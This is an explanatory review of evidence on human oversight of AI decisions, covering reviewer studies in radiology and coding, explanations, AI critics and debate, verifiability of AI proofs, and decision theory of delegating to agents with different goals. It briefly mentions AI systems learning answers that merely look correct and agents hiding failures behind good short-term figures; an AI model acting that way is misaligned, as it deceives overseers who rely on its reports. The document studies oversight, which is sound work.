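The raters in both studies were members of the public. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether specialists are harder to mislead. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

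When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but the experts still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, even though they could see the whole image. A real system would probably make fewer errors than the 12 in 40 in this study, which could make radiologists even less watchful or could give them fewer chances to go wrong.

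AI help can make people more accurate overall while also leading them into new errors. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested physicians who used written reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. Help from the language model DeepSeek-R1 cut the junior physicians' most common error from 88 cases to 21. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right on their own and wrong with the AI. Most of these were borderline cases or had ambiguous reports. A hospital would be right to accept these new errors if it only wants better readings from its junior staff, but it should worry more about them if it relies on those staff to catch the AI's mistakes.

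### Explanations, evidence and critics

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning, but the meta-analysis found no benefit from explanations. That fits earlier research, cited by Shi and colleagues, which found that explanations make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. An AI can usually give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

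Another approach is to show the reviewer the evidence but not the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people checking whether AI-written statements were true. An assistant that showed search results and evidence made people more accurate and led them to trust it more appropriately. When it also showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, people relied on it too much.

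A reviewer who reads three newspaper articles can decide for herself whether they support a claim. If the AI adds that the claim is "true, 95% confident", she has a reason to stop reading. Showing evidence without a verdict works best when there is evidence she can understand, as there is for most factual claims. The AI still influences her because it chooses what to show her, and she can't consider articles it failed to find. Shi and colleagues call this approach a promising starting point but did not test it.

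An AI can also look for faults in another AI's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. The critic found more bugs than human contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This suggests that a person who can't find many errors herself can still help by rejecting the critic's false alarms before they spoil correct decisions. She can check a specific claim, such as that line 40 fails when a list is empty, much more easily than she can search the whole program.

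In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people judged debates about a story they had not read, while the AI debaters could quote from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

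That comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate also gave the judges passages from the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison. Judges heard either two people arguing for opposite answers or a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They were right 84% of the time with the debate and 74% with the single adviser, so the opponent did help. But these judges, too, lacked a text that the debaters had. It is less clear that hearing two arguments will help when the judge can see everything and still can't follow the problem, as with a difficult proof. An earlier experiment, in which each side wrote one argument and could not reply to the other, found no benefit.

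### Forming one's own view first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own opinion, so psychologists have proposed requiring her to give an answer before she sees the AI's. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. In some earlier experiments, cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations.

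*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether physicians could catch an AI's mistakes as the AI got worse. Physicians listened to recordings of heartbeats, which they could replay as often as they liked, and classified each as normal or abnormal. One group saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other group answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and answered again.

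*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a study in which 48 physicians used an AI that was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last stage, the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

Because there were only two possible answers, a physician who noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. One who ignored the AI would have done as well as she could alone. But only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

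Answering first did not help, possibly because in the last stage, when the AI failed, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound that did not match the recording. Physicians who answered first saw the same picture, so their own opinions may have been unreliable from the start. Committing to an answer protects a reviewer's judgment only if she has good evidence for it. The lower score of the group that answered first should be given little weight because so few physicians took part. More than a third of them were still in training, and a medical device seldom drops from 90% accuracy to zero in one session. The trial is better evidence that physicians may not notice a failing system than that answering first does harm.

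Answering first also gave little protection in a study of conversations with an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer. For some students, the adviser was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and they learned this after each one.

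In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued against the student's own answer, and 61% of these students switched to the adviser's. The researchers had picked a question the student was unsure about, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But after four errors in a row, more of them should have kept their answer. The students rated this adviser as unreliable, but they could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or trying to mislead them.

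### Noticing that something is wrong

Across four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a reliable adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. People who got no such feedback followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time. They couldn't tell from the conversation alone which kind of adviser they had. The AI was generally no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. This is a problem for any form of oversight that relies on a person listening to one AI explain itself, but less of a problem for debate, where an opponent argues back.

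Programmers get feedback from the automatic tests they run on their code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when the tests miss an error. They gave 36 people six small programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that made the tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that the tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

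Participants readily noticed errors that made a test fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%) that did not. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer could not have used those ratings to decide which code to review again.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who found the defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task, but this doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more, since fixing a defect also takes time.

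After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had really performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, but it is consistent with the conversation experiments, where feedback was also important. A failed test seems to have made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

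Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about fading attention and skill to people who oversee AI agents. Like her, they recommend regular practice. They also recommend pausing deliberately at important points and rotating reviewers. The programmers' results also support putting effort into better tests. Tests stay just as reliable when run repeatedly, and a failing test alerts nearly anybody to a defect that would otherwise be silent.

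### Routing that has worked

Most of these remedies are meant to make people better at judging the AI's answers, but routing requires less of them. It added almost nothing in the two large studies, but it helped in a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this standard procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI group, a system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and radiologists made the final decision in every case.

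In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. False alarms were about as common in both, at 1.5% and 1.4% of women, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, therefore included interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These include cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results met the trial's goal of showing that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse.

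Mammogram screening is unusually well suited to routing. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so a second reading of a low-risk mammogram will almost never find anything, and the hospital can skip it with little risk. The score only had to identify the cases where a second reading was worth the time. The routers in the two large studies had a harder task, because they had to decide in each case whether a person or an AI was right. The Swedish radiologists were also specialists rather than online raters.

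The trial does not show that routing alone produced the gain. Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms. This help may have led them to some of the extra cancers they found. Similar help misled radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten in that experiment were wrong. The Swedish researchers could find out whether their arrangement worked because missed cancers usually become apparent within a few years.

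## What changes when nobody can check whether the decision was right?

Missed cancers are usually discovered eventually, but many other wrong decisions never are. Without the right answers, an organisation can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate or wrong-override rate, so it can't tell whether review is increasing or reducing the number of correct decisions.

A decision is checkable if somebody can establish with acceptable effort, at once or later, whether it was right. It is unverifiable if nobody can establish this in time to matter, or at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which presents a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, treats verifiability as a matter of degree, ranging from formal proofs, which are easy to verify, to open-ended research, which is not. The table sorts decisions by what would show whether they were right.

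| What would settle it | Example | What a reviewer can add |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap check now | A school timetable in which no teacher may have two classes at once | Making sure the check tests for the right thing |
| A costly check | A long mathematical proof in ordinary prose | Expert reading, where the stakes justify the expense |
| An outcome years later | Approving a drug that may have slow side effects | Facts the AI lacks, and a way to reverse the decision |
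| An outcome that never happens, because somebody chose another option | Detaining a defendant before trial | Facts the AI lacks, though she can't learn from some of her mistakes |
| No fact apart from values | How many unnecessary treatments one avoided death is worth | Priorities, her own or the public's |

A single decision, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, can belong in several rows. Courts learn within months whether a released defendant returns, but they never learn what a detained defendant would have done. How much a person's liberty should weigh against the risk of a crime is a value choice. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have right answers, but even if they do, measuring defendants would not answer this one.

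Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility separately, and it matters most when the outcome comes late. A hospital that can stop a treatment next month can justify starting it on weaker evidence than a surgeon needs before removing an organ.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased AI model. They form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results also have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

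When a proof passes in Lean, a mathematician gains almost nothing by rereading its steps for logical errors. Proofs that haven't been checked this way need a specialist, who may take weeks over one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier test on ten research problems, acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts looked at those attempts, OpenAI considered at least five likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

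Errors in the October manuscripts led OpenAI to withdraw three of them in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign because it would not follow from the previous step.

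Those 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the total, are only the ones in which somebody had found an error by then. The success of the Lean proofs is a poor guide to how many errors remain in the other results. Some may lack a Lean version simply because nobody has written one yet, but results whose arguments are unusually hard to translate or have a gap may also lack one, and these are more likely to be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

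Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A reviewer still has to judge whether the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, and whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the Lean check didn't verify the argument that mathematicians would have read in the paper.

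Checking also requires access. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, came with a Lean certificate for every result. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Nobody outside the committee could verify the proof, even though proofs are about as checkable as anything can be.

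### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who releases a defendant can find out whether he returned to court, but if she detains him, nobody will know whether he would have. So her decision can be checked when she overrides a recommendation to detain, but not when she overrides a recommendation to release. If she overestimates the risk of releasing defendants without a telephone number, she won't discover her mistake, because she detains them. Banks face the same problem with loan applicants they refuse, and employers with people they don't hire.

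A large set of records doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 commit misconduct. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, of whom 8 committed misconduct. The judge detained the other ten people the algorithm would have released. The algorithm's total would be 8 if none of those ten committed misconduct and 18 if all of them did. The judge's total of 12 falls within that range, so the records don't show whether the judge or the algorithm is better.

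Comparing strict and lenient judges gives a partial estimate of how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 out of 100 defendants, of whom 9 commit misconduct, and a lenient judge with similar cases releases 90, of whom 15 do. The 20 extra releases seem to have added six cases of misconduct, which suggests that about 30% of the defendants whom only the strict judge detains would have committed misconduct. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues relied on this kind of comparison. It works if judges receive similar cases, and this simple version also assumes that the lenient judge would release everybody the strict one releases. It can't be used to estimate the misconduct rate among the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detains.

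A reviewer's private information is just as useful when nobody can check whether the decision was right. But she can't learn from her unnecessary detentions unless somebody makes these comparisons and shows her the results.

### Why checking can fall behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that unverified decisions will become more common because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying it. In simplified form, their two costs are

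cost of automating = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost of verifying = expert's wage × time until the truth appears / expert's experience

Finding out whether a decision was right can take anywhere from milliseconds, for a programming error that stops the code from running, to years, for an investment in a new company. A long wait is a burden on the expert even if she spends only an hour on the case, because she is responsible for the result until it is known. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee how a case will turn out.

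A firm will automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and it can verify the task when the cost of checking fits its budget. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that meet both conditions the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form the "runaway risk zone". People keep the tasks that are expensive to automate, whether or not anyone can verify them.

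Suppose an expert's wage is 100, her experience is 10 and the firm will spend up to 500 on verifying a decision (the numbers are invented). Each day of delay costs the wage divided by experience, or 10, so the firm can verify decisions whose results appear within 50 days. With ten times as much computing power, the firm could automate much harder decisions, including many whose results take years, but it could still verify only those whose results appear within 50 days.

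The limit could even fall. In the model, experience comes from routine work and deliberate practice, and it fades at a constant rate, so in the long run

experience = (routine work + practice) / rate of fading

If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody practises to make up for it, experience eventually drops to 5. Each day of delay then costs 20, and the firm can verify only decisions whose results appear within 25 days. Bainbridge observed the same loss of skill among plant operators in 1983.

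Paying for better experts may not help much. If wages rise faster than experience, which Catalini and colleagues think likely at the top of a profession, the best experts work faster but cost more per decision. Firms will then check only a sample of decisions. They will also be tempted to skip checks when somebody else bears the losses from a failure, so Catalini and colleagues recommend making firms liable for the damage their AI systems do.

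The paper contains no measurements of either cost. Its formula assumes that a ten-year wait costs ten times as much as a one-year wait. It also counts any check a machine can do as automated work, so its conclusion that verification remains scarce human work is partly true by definition. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. AI therefore made the proof quick to check as well as to find. Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are a case of "easy verification", where people can use an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Their argument is stronger for investments or economic policy, where people must wait years to see the results and more computing power doesn't shorten the wait.

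### A worker who decides whether to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the choice from the worker's side. She can do a task herself, hand it to an AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. The chance of success when she hands it over is

a + (1 − a) × f × h

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *f* is the share of the AI's errors that she detects, and *h* is her own accuracy when she redoes the task. This is the break-even sum with a wrong-override rate of zero, so the model is generous to reviewers, who never spoil a correct answer. Checking takes effort, and each further error costs more effort to find.

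The paper's illustrative values show how a better AI can produce worse results. A worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She values success at 8 and failure at −6, a difference of 14. Suppose she is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worthwhile. Handing the task over would save effort that she values at 1, but it would also lower the chance of success by ten percentage points, an average loss of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4. The loss is larger than the saving, so she does the work herself.

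Now the AI improves to 70%. The worker loses only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 by handing over to it, so she does, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Success is worth 26 more than failure to her employer, who therefore loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 and gains only 0.3 from the unit of effort she saves. She hands over because she gets most of the benefit of the saved effort while her employer bears most of the loss from errors, not because she has misjudged the AI or is unusually lazy.

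In the basic model, if a worker benefits from handing one task to the AI, she benefits from handing over all of them, so a small improvement in the AI can move her from doing every task herself to doing none. Huang and colleagues find that this switch becomes gradual if the downside to her of delegating another task grows as she delegates more.

The model assumes that the worker always feels the consequences of success and failure, but she often doesn't when nobody can check her decisions. To extend the example, suppose the outcome of only one decision in five ever becomes known. The difference between success and failure is then worth 14/5 = 2.8 to her on average. Even with the original AI, she loses only 0.28 by handing over the work and saves 1, so she hands it over and the success rate falls to 65%.

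An employer who can't see results may still be able to see effort. In the model, rewarding visible checking makes more workers check. But a worker can appear to check by leaving a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays to show how an organisation could fit the model to data, but they don't test the model. The clinician matched the experts' findings completely in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time per case by about a third. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, but a busy clinician might accept a small loss of accuracy to save that much time, even if the hospital might not.

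### Whose judgment is untested?

Some people conclude that AI should handle the decisions that can be checked and people should keep the rest, because an AI's record on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks. One reason is that developers can reward correct answers in training only where they know them. Elsewhere, a system may learn to produce answers that merely look correct. Catalini and colleagues warn that in fields such as corporate strategy, AI agents can do well on quarterly figures and argue persuasively while the real failure stays hidden for years.

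Human judgment on these decisions is as untested as the AI's. An adviser who has spent thirty years recommending long-term economic policies may never have received clear feedback on any of them, so her experience doesn't show that her advice was right. Catalini and colleagues illustrate what they call "shaky verification" with thalidomide, a drug whose long-term side effects biologists had not yet been able to verify, and with the complex securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. People made both mistakes without modern AI. Even in the studies that Grove and Meehl counted, where the correct answer did become known, clinicians seldom beat a simple formula. There is little reason to expect their judgment to be better when they get no feedback.

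The choice between an AI and a person for unverifiable decisions depends on how accurate each is on checkable tasks and how likely that skill is to carry over. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on checkable tasks and the person 80%, and that on unverifiable tasks each keeps that accuracy if the skill carries over and drops to 60% if it doesn't. Let *r* be the probability that the AI's skill carries over and *s* the probability that the person's does. The AI's expected accuracy is then 60% + 30*r* and the person's is 60% + 20*s*, so the AI is the better choice if *r* is more than two thirds of *s*. If the person's skill is 90% likely to carry over, the AI's needs to be only a little more than 60% likely. In this example, doubt about whether the AI's skill carries over justifies keeping the person only if it is considerably greater than the same doubt about the person.

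Whether an AI's record on checkable cases is good evidence about the others depends largely on why some cases can be checked and others can't. If a hospital takes a biopsy from a randomly chosen tenth of its patients, an AI's accuracy on those patients is good evidence about the other nine tenths. If it takes biopsies only from patients with an obvious lump, the AI's record, like a doctor's, is weak evidence about patients without one. The unformalised manuscripts are probably more like the patients without a lump than like the rest of a random sample.

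Knowing equally little about how well a person and an AI decide also doesn't make them equally risky. If a country uses one AI system for every asylum claim and its skill doesn't carry over from decisions that can be checked, it may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A thousand officials are more likely to make different mistakes, and their disagreements give some warning of errors. The officials may well share a prejudice, though, which would shrink this advantage. Where neither the AI's nor the officials' track record applies, it is probably sensible to try the AI first on reversible decisions and to keep some people deciding similar cases separately.

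### Should AI advice replace one's own reasons?

Someone who receives an AI's answer to a question she can't check has to decide what to do with her own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies an older debate about human experts to this choice. Under preemptionism, an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons, so if a reliable AI reports that a mole is cancerous, a doctor should stop weighing her own view of its colour and shape. Under the total evidence view, she should add the AI's judgment to her other reasons and give it substantial weight.

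The argument for letting an authority's judgment replace your own depends on the authority's record. If the AI is right more often than you are, mixing in your own weaker reasons will probably lower your accuracy. Much of the evidence on reviewers supports this, including the experiment in which people adjusted an accurate lie detector's verdicts and made them worse.

Lange rejects replacement for three main reasons. An AI can miss something the user knows, and its good record may lead her to assume it has taken everything into account. AI systems can also shape what people read and believe, which makes the systems' errors harder for them to notice. And an opaque system gives no reasons for its answer, so a doctor who discards her own reasons is left with none.

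His alternative is to defer by default but to withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In a well-tested area, this rule comes close to replacing the user with the AI, since a user with no special information follows the AI. The rule also agrees with the decision theory, in which a person improves on the AI mainly through private information. But she has to recognise when she has such information. The bail judges who did worse than their tool presumably also thought they had noticed something the tool did not account for.

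An AI can't build a direct track record on questions whose answers never become known, so under Lange's rule the user shouldn't defer to it unless a record from similar cases counts as validation. The user then relies on her own reasons, which the rule doesn't require anyone to validate. The same requirement would disqualify her too if it applied to both. The rule is therefore better as a warning against blind trust in the AI than as a reason to trust the person more.

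Lange also argues that weighing the AI's advice keeps experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for reasons to disagree. He offers no measurements, and experts who agree with the AI day after day may stop looking for those reasons. If people lose the skill of judging for themselves, nobody will be able to tell when an exception applies, and because the decisions can't be checked, no visible failures will reveal the loss.

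### Ways to check part of a decision

People can sometimes check parts of a decision, or its early results, even when nobody can check the whole. One method is to ask for forecasts of intermediate outcomes. Suppose an AI recommends a reading programme because it predicts the programme will raise employment in fifteen years. Nobody can wait that long to judge the recommendation, but the AI and an official who disagrees with it can both forecast next year's attendance and the following year's reading scores.

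The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. By the usual statistical standard, distinguishing a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes nearly 300 independent forecasts from each. A single school programme won't produce that many, but a ministry that records forecasts for all its programmes might collect enough in a few years.

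Good forecasts of reading scores don't prove that higher scores lead to jobs. An AI rewarded for raising the scores may also find ways to raise them that do nothing for employment. Forecasts are safer as a test of how well somebody understands the situation than as a target.

A second method is to split the decision into parts and check the ones that can be checked. If a recommendation depends on ten independent steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. If people can check and correct eight of them, the figure rises to about 90%. That assumes the two unchecked steps are no harder than the rest. If the AI gets each of those right only 70% of the time, the whole recommendation is right about half the time, however carefully people check the other eight. Errors can also come from a mismatch between parts, as with the Navier–Stokes paper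 and the Lean proof that didn't match it. People have to do the checking themselves, because in the experiments on subtask delegation they tended to accept the AI's wrong answers to the smaller questions too.

Random audits are best suited to checks that take a lot of work. If specialists chose 100 of the unformalised mathematical results at random and found no serious errors, they could be fairly confident that the serious error rate was below about 3%. (At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 results is only about 5%.) The choice has to be random because mathematicians who pick what interests them will read the famous results closely and skip the obscure ones.

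Auditing a decision afterwards can't reveal an outcome that never happened, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. The test has to be part of the decision itself. For example, a court could release a random share of the defendants who fall just short of the threshold for release, then compare what they do with what the judge and the tool predicted. A lender could do the same with loans it would narrowly refuse. Some of those loans will fail, and some of those defendants may hurt somebody. It would be indefensible to complete the experiment by also detaining a random share of the people who would otherwise be released.

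The fourth method is to ask separate systems the same question and look at where they disagree. If two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because both could be wrong, and how often that happens depends on whether their errors are independent or tend to coincide.

| | Independent errors | Half of each system's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
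| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| They agree | 82% | 90% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When the two systems make the same errors, they agree more often and so look more reliable, but the answers they agree on are wrong nearly five times as often. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence and expect it wherever firms use AI to verify AI. Their model assumes the problem is large rather than estimating its size. Measuring it requires cases with known answers, and the systems' errors may overlap more or less on those cases than on the rest.

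In tests by Shi and colleagues, two AI models tended to fail on the same items, so a person's separate answer may give better warning of an error than a second model's, even if she is less accurate than either model. She has to answer before she sees the models' answers. If she disagrees with them, the organisation doesn't yet know who is right, but it knows where to use an expensive check and which irreversible steps to delay.

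## When is it rational to hand decisions to an AI whose goals may differ from ours?

An AI can be right about every fact and still decide badly for the people who rely on it if it pursues something other than what they want. That alone doesn't rule out delegation, since people already delegate to agents whose goals differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari et al., 2026) gives the examples of financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time on a case than the patient would like. Clients and patients accept this because advisers and doctors know so much more than they do.

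Nobody can be certain of an AI's goals or abilities. According to the paper, whether the same reasoning justifies delegating to it depends on three properties. Accuracy is how close the AI's beliefs are to the truth. Alignment is how closely its goals match those of the person who delegates. Reach is the range of decisions and options the AI comes to face, which may be wider than that person's. For example, a system that trades shares every millisecond faces opportunities and dangers that never arise for somebody who checks the market once a day.

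### Trusting an agent with every decision

In the simplest case, the AI has the same goals as the person and differs only in its beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. In a medical version, a patient's infection is either bacterial or viral, and the doctor thinks the two are equally likely. The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so her expected payoff is 0 whichever she picks.

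She also knows how the AI's beliefs depend on the truth. If the infection is bacterial, the AI will give that an 80% probability, expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the treatment for bacteria and −0.6 from the treatment for viruses, and choose correctly. If the infection is viral, the AI will be 90% sure of that, expect 0.8 from the treatment for viruses, and again choose correctly. The AI is never certain, but it always chooses the right treatment because it always considers the true cause more likely. Delegating is therefore worth 1, and deciding alone is worth 0.

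*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite case, an "anti-expert" that always assigns 80% probability to the false possibility. Delegating the same decision to it would be worth −1.

Delegating one decision is much easier to justify than delegating all of them, which Dorst and colleagues compare to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that if the two share the same goals, a person should be willing to do this exactly when she has total trust in the agent:

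E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, t is any threshold and E is the person's own expectation. If she learns that the agent's expectation of X is at least t, then hers must be at least t too.

Delegating every decision to an AI requires total trust. Suppose it fails in one place. A company's AI estimates the value of used machines, and the manager knows that those it values at $100,000 or more are worth $80,000 on average. If somebody offers a machine for $100,000, the AI will buy it whenever its estimate is at least that high, and the company will lose $20,000 on average when it does. The manager would do better to refuse all such offers herself. Any other failure of total trust creates the same problem, because if X is worth less than t on average when the AI values it at t or more, somebody could offer X at a price of t.

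A principle older than total trust requires the person to copy the agent's beliefs, which leads to a contradiction when experts doubt themselves. Suppose a forecaster is only 70% sure that she is the expert to follow. Anyone who assumes that she is the expert must be 100% sure of it, and so can't adopt her 70%. Total trust avoids this contradiction because it only requires that when the agent's expectation passes a threshold, the person's does too.

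### When the goals differ

Suppose a hospital lets an AI order supplies. Getting a delivery an hour sooner is worth $20 to the hospital but $25 under the AI's goals. Both would pay a $15 surcharge for the faster delivery and refuse a $30 one. If the surcharge is $22, the AI pays it and the hospital loses $2. So the hospital should keep at least one decision for itself, however well the AI predicts delivery times.

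Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. It is rational for a person to delegate every decision to an AI only if, after learning what it believes and values, she would agree with its preference between every pair of options. If she would disagree about even one pair, she wouldn't want to delegate a decision in which those were the only two options. The proof assumes that the decisions under consideration are varied enough to include that one, and that both sides always maximise expected utility, which real AI systems often don't. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if delegating everything is this hard to justify with a transparent and consistent agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one.

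The theorem shows that some decision would go wrong, but not how often it will come up or how much it will cost. If the surcharge is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, only 5% of orders fall between $20 and $25, and the average loss on those is $2.50, so the misalignment costs the hospital an average of 12.5 cents per order. If the AI's better predictions save more than that, the hospital should delegate its ordering. This is context-specific delegation, where a person hands over one kind of decision because she expects to gain on average.

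An average is reliable only if the mix of decisions stays the same. A supplier who discovered that the AI would pay up to $25 could set every surcharge at $24, and the hospital would lose $4 on every order. Small differences in goals are therefore more dangerous when other people can choose which decisions the AI faces.

In another of the paper's examples, greater accuracy does not make up for misalignment. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the amount or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Before deciding, Bob can learn one amount that is not in the box. If he shared her goals, he would leave the box shut after ruling out the 8, since −5 and 3 average −1, and delegating to him would be worth 2.33. But opening the box also adds 4 to Bob's payoff or subtracts 3 from it, with equal probability, and Alice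 doesn't know which. If it adds 4, he always opens the box, and if it subtracts 3, he opens it only after ruling out the −5. Delegating is then worth 1.92 to Alice. Bob's knowledge adds 0.33 to her payoff but his different goals reduce it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

The two figures are close, so Alice should switch to delegating if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that Bob shares her goals completely.

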